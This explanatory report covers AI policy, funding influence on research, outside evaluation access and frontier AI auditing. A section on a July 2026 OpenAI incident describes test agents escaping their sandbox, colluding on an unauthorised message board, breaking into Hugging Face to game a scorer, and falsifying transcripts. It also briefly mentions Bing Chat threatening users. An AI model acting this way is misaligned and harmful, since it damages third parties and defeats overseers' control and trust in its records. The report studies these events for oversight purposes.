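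The Singapore Consensus sorts safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also looks for subjects on which competitors can safely cooperate. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, compete for customers but share information about accidents. AI developers could similarly share methods for verifying safety claims without helping a rival build a stronger model. This agreement is useful, but it covers what scientists should study, and getting governments to agree on what companies may build is much harder.

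The same few people work on several of these projects. Bengio chairs the international assessment, led one of the EU's drafting groups, helped plan the Singapore conference and reviewed the California draft. Bommasani was a lead writer in California, a vice-chair in the EU and a writer of the 2026 assessment. This overlap helps good ideas spread quickly and makes it easier to keep laws compatible. But when several of these documents recommend the same thing, a legislator shouldn't count them as separate opinions.

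### How much evidence should a law need?

Bommasani is also central to a dispute about evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), he and 16 co-authors argued that policy should follow scientific understanding, and that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" measures. They wanted researchers first to classify the risks and measure how much AI adds to each, and then to match possible policies to different circumstances.

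Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a demand for more evidence can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure or have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Casper and colleagues added that tobacco and oil interests used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that the 2024 article didn't disclose several co-authors' company ties.

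Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how the developer does it and often require documentation, like a nutrition label requirement. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

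The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. The 2024 article, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, also called for incident reporting and more study of transparency rules. By June 2025 Bommasani was a lead writer of a report that recommended several of the same process rules because they generate evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence, noting that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much proof a government needs for stronger measures, such as banning a model's release.

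The evidence on biological weapons shows why a high standard is attractive. The Assembly committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four possible pandemic viruses within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots added to an ordinary internet search. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave beginners no clear advantage, came out only after Newsom had signed SB 53. A California ban on models based on the MIT exercise would have been poorly supported. The state required disclosure instead, which is still reasonable whichever study is the better guide to newer models.

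California's experience also gives Casper and colleagues some support. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence. He didn't sign its successor until a year later, and that bill left out the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. But legislators made the last cuts to satisfy opponents, after experts Newsom had chosen recommended outside assessment, so more evidence wouldn't necessarily have saved the audits.

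Both arguments have weaknesses. A high standard of evidence is hard to apply unless someone specifies how high it is and who must meet it. If it applies only to regulators, developers can keep releasing models while the question is open and have little reason to publish evidence that would settle it.

Casper and colleagues choose historical cases in which delay did great harm, so their cases don't show how often early alarms are mistaken. They also call the main drawback of model registration, some unnecessary paperwork, "practically negligible" beside the risks of AI. That may be right for registration, but other process rules can have more serious drawbacks. The trade associations in California warned that spies and criminals would want the confidential risk summaries that developers must send to the state. A framework that nobody checks could also reassure the public without making anyone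 safer.

SB 53 should provide a partial test of whether process rules produce useful evidence, because from 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the developers. Most of that information will still come from the companies. Casper and colleagues looked for 15 measures, including independent risk assessment, in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In February 2025, none of the seven fully required independent risk assessment.

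## Do funders and employers shape what institutes find and publish?

Funders and employers clearly influence which questions researchers study, and companies decide what their own staff may publish. There is much less evidence that funders or employers change what researchers find. Many researchers have undisclosed ties to technology companies, but a tie doesn't prove that a finding is biased. The most careful count of undisclosed ties covers research on social media, so it is only an analogy for research on AI risk.

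### Four kinds of influence

Someone who pays for research could choose its questions, control the data, block publication, or give researchers reason to hope for a job or another grant. The table lists the evidence that would reveal each kind of influence.

| Kind of influence | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | A company funds research on careless users but none on its own product | Researchers who narrowly won a grant change subject more often than those who narrowly missed it |
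| Access to data | A company shares records with people who study productivity and refuses people who study harm | A list of accepted and refused requests, by subject |
| Control of publication | A manager blocks a paper that makes the company's model look bad | A list of every study that staff began, compared with those the company released |
| Expected jobs or grants | A student who hopes to work for a company softens her criticism of it | People who later join a company criticised it less beforehand than similar colleagues who never joined |

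Outsiders almost never have evidence this good. Most studies count ties between researchers and companies, which shows only that companies had an opportunity to influence the research.

Evidence from other fields gives good reason to look for funder influence on AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies with no industry funding to reach a favourable conclusion rather than an unfavourable one.

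A company can get results like these without corrupting anyone, by funding only scientists whose honest work already suits its interests, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). The money helps those scientists publish more and win promotion, so their views gain influence. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for extensive research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Even when such research is sound, it can draw attention away from sugar.

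### How common are ties to technology companies?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known early count of academics' ties to technology companies, compared those companies with the tobacco industry. By 1986 the tobacco companies' research council had given more than $130 million to independent scientists, who had published nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar patterns at 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Casper and colleagues' summary, they found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for these companies or received money or awards from them.

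The phrase "at some point" gives a small award ten years ago the same weight as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory today. Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the AI conference, from 2015 to 2019. All but one had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of the companies, and the exception featured four heads of AI from large banks. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies set out to influence academics. The tobacco industry's motives became public only through lawsuits, and they had no comparable documents for these companies.

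Bosten and Kleinberg covered a longer period, from 2000 to 2024. They collected 58,687 papers on language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, and searched the authors' stated affiliations for companies. They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. It was highest at the leading conferences and only 18% at workshops.

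The study treats all of these papers as having a conflict of interest, though it stresses that a person with a conflict may not act on it. But readers could already see these ties, because authors list their employers on their papers. The method would miss a professor with a large grant from Google who listed only her university. The figures are better evidence of how closely companies work with researchers outside industry, since about 90% of the papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry.

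*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers and reports that work funded by large technology companies has a declining presence at top AI conferences. Yet other researchers increasingly cite that work, as they do papers written inside companies. The funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite research without industry money less. This could mean that company funding is narrowing the field, or that its recipients work on similar problems.

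### Hidden ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, came closest to measuring ties that readers can't see. They examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they searched public records for a job at Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, funding from one of them, or joint work with their staff. They counted only ties recent enough to be covered by the journal's own rules, within three to five years.

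About 49% of the papers had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20% showed any link to industry, even counting the authors' listed employers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

A small group of researchers had most of the industry ties. Only 21% of authors had any tie, and 10% of them received 79% of the company support, measured in years. Nearly everyone who had written six or more of the papers had a tie. Some of these prominent researchers also judge other people's work. Among papers with an academic editor, 35% had one with recent industry ties, and none of the published papers disclosed those ties.

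The 49% figure depends on a broad definition. The most common tie was earlier joint work with a company's staff, which many scientists wouldn't regard as a conflict. But public records are very incomplete. When the researchers checked them against editors' CVs, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The count may therefore make the typical tie look more serious than it is and still miss many grants.

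Companies also seem more involved in some subjects than in others. Ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how the platforms themselves work. This is consistent with companies preferring research that blames users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the money changed what researchers studied or went to people already studying those subjects. They also didn't test whether researchers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies. They disclose some interests of their own, including Microsoft funding that two of them have received through their research centre.

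Researchers who study social media depend on the platforms for much of their data, whereas anyone can ask a released AI model questions and record its answers. Company influence is therefore probably weaker in research that tests released models than in social media research. It could be just as strong in research on how people use chatbots, because the companies hold the conversations.

There is even less evidence about how the prospect of a company job affects researchers' work. The incentive is large. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) cites reports that Meta offered top AI researchers packages of around $100 million or more. Few students can expect that much, but many can expect far better pay at a company than at a university. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. That would be a good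 start, but it would miss people who became less critical before they applied.

Prestige could have a similar effect even when no money is involved. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one expert worried that everyone trusts AI companies because they supposedly have the best scientists. Another thought safety researchers were prejudiced against traditional academia. These are individual impressions, but they suggest why a young researcher might want a company's approval even if she never plans to work there.

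### A complaint about undisclosed ties

Casper and colleagues criticized the 2024 article about evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four were company co-founders: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together.ai), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). Future AI laws could affect all six companies.

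In October 2024 the group had added a note to the article that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own, without naming the people or the companies. Casper and colleagues thank two of the article's other authors, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions, but don't record any answer to the complaint. The revised version the group published in July 2025 lists company positions, including Li's at World Labs and Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale.

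The complaint was fair, because a legislator who reads a call for caution about AI laws should know if some of the people making it run AI companies. But it doesn't show that these ties affected what the group wrote. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) also called for more transparency and better monitoring of harm after release, and companies might well dislike both. Requiring a high standard of evidence before governments pass strong laws suits the companies, but people without company ties can sincerely want that too.

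### What companies hold back

Corporate institutes' ties are obvious, because the company pays the researchers and decides what they may release. Recent reports suggest that some companies have become stricter about what they allow out.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish research. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. The scientists also said the company had held back research showing Google's own models performing worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's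 DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

A delay to protect a trade secret doesn't distort the scientific record much, because the result eventually comes out. Holding back unflattering comparisons distorts it more, because readers see only the ones that Google's models win. DeepMind might have withheld work on OpenAI's weaknesses to give OpenAI time to fix a flaw, or to avoid provoking it into publishing similar work about Google. The evidence is testimony from insiders, so it can't show how many papers the company stopped. But Google wrote nearly two-thirds of the company papers that Strauss and colleagues counted, so a stricter policy there could noticeably change what outsiders know about corporate research.

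An employer can also change what its researchers study without interfering with any paper. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win two of its creators a Nobel Prize. A university could hardly order its professors to change subjects like this.

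The best-documented cases of suppression concern Meta's social media and virtual reality products. Four staff members gave Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025), the staff said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the allegation about the lawyers is true, even a complete list of Meta's studies would not show the full extent of the suppression, because researchers may never have begun some of the most important ones.

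Companies can also make a result look better or worse through their choice of statistical test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers once accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. When Meta worked with academics on the 2020 American election, the team used a much stricter method. They estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Adjusting for the number of effects they had tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so they reported no significant effect, although the result would have met the earlier 10% standard.

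Researchers who test many effects at once should make such an adjustment, because some results will appear significant by chance. But the same company could use a lenient test when looking for good news and a strict one when looking for bad news, and have a respectable reason each time.

### When companies release bad news

Companies sometimes help publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI gave METR the access it needed to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR reported how often the model cheated. Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, gave Demirer and colleagues internal data for the study that found AI increased the number of finished releases far less than it increased lines of code.

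The Microsoft case is the better evidence of openness. When a company warns that its model cheats cleverly or could help someone make a weapon, it also advertises the model's abilities. Software that produces a lot of code but very few extra products is much harder to present in a flattering way. Still, the developers did release more software, and neither finding threatened the company's main business.

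These cases show that companies don't suppress everything unfavourable, but not how much they do suppress, because outsiders see only the findings that come out. The companies' record would be more convincing if they also listed every study their institutes began and explained why they abandoned any of them.

### Foundations and governments

Foundations, like companies, choose which questions to fund, though people who worry about company money often treat foundation money as neutral. None of the counts above includes foundation grants as ties, so there are no comparable figures for them. Wallsten reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received more than $100 million by 2025, with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. Open Philanthropy was also a major supporter of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

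A foundation that fears human extinction will naturally fund people who study it. That is a legitimate use of a donor's money, but a large number of papers on extinction partly reflects the donor's priorities. Counting each paper as an independent judgement that the risk is serious would therefore be a mistake. The same applies to foundations that fund research on discrimination or the power of large companies.

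Foundations have less control over the other stages of research. Unlike AI companies, they don't hold the records of chatbot conversations that researchers need, and they don't sell the products under study. The main danger is that if one foundation pays for most of the jobs in a small field, a researcher who annoys it has few other places to work. Wallsten considers a single funder dangerous even if its intentions are good.

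Governments can openly change an institute's purpose. The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with only $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Secretary described its earlier mission as "censorship". Wallsten says that its mission changed from safety to deregulation, but his own inventory of institutes lists its current work as setting standards and identifying risks. The government changed the institute's priorities, but nothing in Wallsten's account suggests that it altered a test result.

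He also argues that Britain's institute suffered a similar fate when it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This overstates the similarity. The new name suggested a narrower purpose, but the institute has since published some of the hardest tests of frontier models, including the attacks on simulated companies described earlier. A government institute can continue such work under a new name if ministers still fund its staff and let them publish.

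### Why Oxford closed its institute

Universities rarely tell professors what to conclude, but they control jobs, buildings and fundraising. The Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty from 2005. It had a budget of about £1 million a year before 2018, when it won a grant of up to £13.3 million. According to Wallsten, the faculty stopped the institute from raising money in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023, and the university closed the institute in April 2024.

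The institute blamed administrative friction, while some accounts also mention controversies around its director. Wallsten thinks that a centre with so much outside money and a higher public profile than its host department didn't fit a system built to manage faculty and degree programmes. His explanation is plausible, but it also supports his case for an institute outside any university. There is little sign that Oxford objected to the institute's findings or subject, since the university still has its AI Governance Initiative. Even so, staff who are free to write what they like can still lose their jobs over an administrative dispute.

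### Would disclosure be enough?

The easiest remedy is to make researchers disclose their ties. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the main association for language-processing research did not require a conflict-of-interest statement in its code of ethics. They propose a simple statement or a box to tick when authors submit a paper. This would reveal the grants that they couldn't detect in their own count.

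A box probably isn't enough. The journals in the social media study already had disclosure rules, yet fewer than half of the papers with ties disclosed them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to correct old papers, and they suggest that independent authors state exactly which kinds of tie they don't have. Companies and foundations could also help by publishing complete lists of the researchers they fund. An editor could then check an author's statement in a few minutes instead of relying on the author's memory or honesty.

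Abdalla and Abdalla favour the much stronger remedy of ending or severely limiting financial relationships between companies and academics. This would deal with grants and consulting fees, but it could end many of the arrangements through which outsiders see company data. Public health researchers could study smokers without the tobacco industry's help, but researchers who want to know what people ask a chatbot usually need the company's help. A narrower ban would make more sense, for example on company money for people who advise governments on AI law.

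### Public computing and larger teams

Stanford HAI's leaders want universities to become less dependent on companies. They argue that corporate laboratories are turning away from open science, and cite DeepMind's restrictions and Meta's drastic cuts to FAIR, its research unit. They propose "team science", in which academics from several subjects work alongside professional software engineers, as researchers do in companies. University centres on different continents would share leadership, computing power, data, models and staff.

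In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). HAI would also probably benefit from such a programme, and it wants industry among its partners.

More public computing would still be useful. A professor who could train a fairly large model on a public cluster wouldn't need a company's permission to study how training makes models deceptive. But the cluster wouldn't give her access to chatbot users' conversations or stop her best students from leaving for better pay. Governments would also gain influence over which projects get computing time. The change at the US AI Safety Institute is a good reason to have a committee of scientists make those decisions using published criteria.

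### An institute that funders can't control

Wallsten's proposed institute is meant to remove funders' influence altogether. Two or three AI companies and one or two foundations would start it, and donors would eventually provide a $250 million endowment. The annual budget would be about $12 million, or 4.8% of the endowment. Donors would have no board seats, no veto and no way to take the money back. About 14 scholars would choose their own questions within a broad programme on how AI companies and countries compete and which rules might work.

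He gives companies a selfish reason to pay. If nobody trusts the available research, governments may overreact after an accident, and the public may turn against AI. But he recognises that founders have the most influence at the beginning, when they choose the board and the mandate. A company that can't withdraw its money later could still help appoint people whose views it likes.

Wallsten raises several more objections himself. Existing approaches, such as aviation safety rules and nuclear weapons inspections, might work well enough for AI without any new theory. Several institutes might do better than one. Regulation can also protect large companies from smaller rivals, and controlling AI might require governments to control computing in general. His most basic doubt is whether AI presents a single problem that 14 scholars could define. AI may be more like the internet, which people learned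 to govern gradually, with some serious failures.

Wallsten replies mainly that an unnecessary institute would waste $12 million a year, while a lack of good ideas in a crisis could cost far more. This argument would justify almost any cheap institute, so it doesn't show that this one would produce anything useful. He partly addresses that problem by proposing that the institute change or close if its research hasn't informed a single decision by a government or company after five years. But an irrevocable endowment would make it easy for the scholars to carry on regardless, so someone outside the institute would need the power to enforce that condition.

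The institute would also do without access to companies' models and data, so that it never has to rely on their goodwill. That would suit work on theory, such as how rival developers respond to one another, but it would suit another planned product much less well, a yearly assessment of whether safety frameworks restrain the companies. For that assessment, the scholars would see only what the companies chose to disclose.

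## Can outside researchers check what AI companies report?

Outside researchers can check some of what AI companies report, but mostly only what the companies allow. Anyone can test a released model. To check a claim about an unreleased model, an internal test or a company's security, a researcher needs access that only the company can grant, usually under a confidential contract. Two proposals from January 2026 describe what better access would involve. An investigation at OpenAI that summer was unusually open for the industry but fell well short of both proposals.

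### What a checker needs

Suppose a company reports that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. To check this before release, an outside researcher has to use the model, preferably a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. She needs information about how the company tested it, and enough time to design, run and repeat her own tests. She also needs to know that the company won't ban or sue her, and that she can publish what she finds.

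Few outside researchers get the access, time and information they need to check what companies report. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that most can only send a model questions and read its answers. Time is often short too. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Information can also be limited. In one evaluation, OpenAI said METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, and METR had to take the company's word for it.

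### Three levels of access

The EU code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't say what counts as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the tester can do | What she can find | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black box) | Question the model, read its reasoning, use versions without refusal training and switch off the safety filters | Obvious weaknesses and dangerous abilities | Fairly low, though a dishonest tester could misuse an unfiltered model |
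| AL2 (grey box) | Train the model further on her own data, see how likely it was to choose each word, and see how the filters respond | Abilities that ordinary questions miss, and weak points in the filters | She could work out the model's size and design, or leak ways round the filters |
| AL3 (white box) | Inspect and change the model's internal workings, and test the filters separately | Hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance | She could reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights |

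The tester also gets more information at each level. At AL1 the company tells her which topics it excluded from the training data and what standing instructions the model receives. At AL2 it describes its own test methods in detail, and at AL3 it hands over full internal reports and transcripts.

AL2 can reveal dangerous answers that are too rare to find reliably at AL1. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. At AL2 she can calculate its probability without waiting for it to appear. If the answer is three tokens long and the model gives them probabilities of 10%, 2% and 5% in turn, she can multiply the three (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05) and get one in 10,000. With millions of users, an answer that rare would still come up often. The calculation only covers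 the exact wording she checks, so she still has to guess what to look for.

Further training can also bring out abilities that safety training suppressed without removing. White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, have revealed harmful behaviour in open-weight models that questions alone missed. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying these methods on a closed model.

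Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. OpenAI has already let outsiders train its models on their own data and see word probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters. But Charnock's team relied on public information, so they may not have known about some better private arrangements.

Matching AL1, the lowest access level, to the code's "best practice" standard makes current practice sound better than it is. AL1 also requires at least 20 working days, so an evaluator who gets every kind of access on its list for only one week still falls short of it. Companies cannot always make up for a lack of one kind of access by providing another. A tester with a complete description of the training data could still miss a backdoor that is visible only inside the model, and a tester with white-box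 access for three days would have little time to use it.

### From testing a model to auditing a company

Even a perfect test of one model can give a false picture of the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. The company may use a riskier model internally. It may change the model's filters or give the model new tools after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The company may also protect its product well but leave its training computers exposed.

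Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues propose that auditors examine whole AI companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. More than 40 people contributed to the proposal, including some from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out the audits and so stand to benefit from demand for them.

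The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can have in the auditor's conclusion. They differ from access levels, which describe what a tester can see. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box access to one system, with some documents and interviews | Glaring problems | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
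| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents and interviews across the company | Carelessness, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
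| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. The top two levels need technology that doesn't exist yet. AAL-4 is mainly for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

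The levels would be useful even if few companies went beyond the first, because they would show how much assurance an audit provides. An AAL-1 auditor might report that she found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. A minister who reads only that an independent auditor has approved the company could easily mistake this for an AAL-3 conclusion. Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each audit depends on, such as the model version, and want the audit to lapse when those change.

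### Who would oversee the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations do most of the auditing under public supervision. They doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want a single institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. But they think purely private audits could become an empty routine.

They therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would be a nonprofit that set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait a set period first. If a company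 refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

Financial auditing is only a partly encouraging precedent. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors still struggle with conflicts of interest despite the reforms after Enron, and that they can follow procedures carefully and still miss a serious problem. AI auditors would also lack the kind of detailed rules that accountants have long had for company accounts, because nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for a safe frontier model.

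### The case for a safe harbour

Most people who test AI models have no contract with the developer. They use the public product, whose terms of service often forbid attempts to make it produce harmful material, even though a safety tester may need to try this. In March 2024 an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, asked companies for legal protection, meaning a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and technical protection, meaning a promise not to suspend their accounts for such work.

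The argument for promising not to ban or sue outside researchers is that fear of either discourages useful research, especially research that could embarrass the company. A company can invite researchers to test its models, but it is unlikely to choose its harshest critics. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who look for security flaws.

A criminal could also claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice, and would leave careless testers liable for harm. This seems sensible, though someone independent of the companies would have to decide what counts as good practice. California's legislators left such protection out of SB 53. Even a strong safe harbour would cover only models that outsiders can already access.

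### What happened when OpenAI let investigators in

The most serious known incident of 2026 happened in July, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. The company's agents got past the controls that should have isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model, which outsiders couldn't access. A successful audit of OpenAI's released products could therefore have missed the danger, which is the first of the errors Brundage and colleagues had described.

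OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts of the agents' work and unusually generous use of its models to analyse the data, and its staff answered questions. METR and Redwood took no payment.

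The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust them on this, but such a statement is much better than edits that readers aren't told about.

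Wijk and colleagues established a good deal in a short time:

- About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission.
- About 700 of them joined the attack. They knew that it was outside their task and unethical.
- The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible.
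- Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, though only on a small scale.

The finding about motive matters because a company that thought its agents only wanted the answers might hide the answers better without fixing the actual cause. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they falsified transcripts to deceive the scorer, not people. But people who investigate AI systems rely heavily on such records, and in future they will need to check them against other evidence.

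### Where the two reports differ

The two reports differ more in scope than in their conclusions. OpenAI tried to explain how the whole incident happened, while the outsiders focused on what the agents did and why. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack, and concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

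METR and Redwood could not check this part of the story. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI had defined (Greenblatt, 2026). Their review did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims, so their own report should not be taken as confirmation of OpenAI's account. OpenAI did bring in other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

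OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the missed warnings itself and letting critics of its methods read the agents' reasoning. But the most important question about the company is why its staff didn't stop the agents earlier, given those warnings, and the public has mainly OpenAI's word on that. Airline crash investigators have more independence, because the airline can't choose which week they study or which facts they publish.

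METR has since called for fuller investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wants outsiders to find out whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. The August report did this well, but six days is less than even an AAL-1 audit would normally take under the audit proposal.

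### What has changed since September?

As of December 2026, the companies' newest arrangements for outside evaluation are still voluntary. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could solve the problem of short visits and might notice warning signs before an incident instead of reconstructing them afterwards. How well this works will depend largely on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can examine internal models, and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

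On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. An external audit could be anything from a three-week test to years of unrestricted access, so the accord will add little if companies choose the least demanding kind.

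State legislators have also taken up audits, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with two bills from 2025. As introduced, California's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

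New York is paying for its own testers. Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, a public university, on 10 November. Her office had announced the centre in January, with a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state (Office of Governor Hochul, 2026). Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) names its interim directors as Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who leads research at Columbia University.

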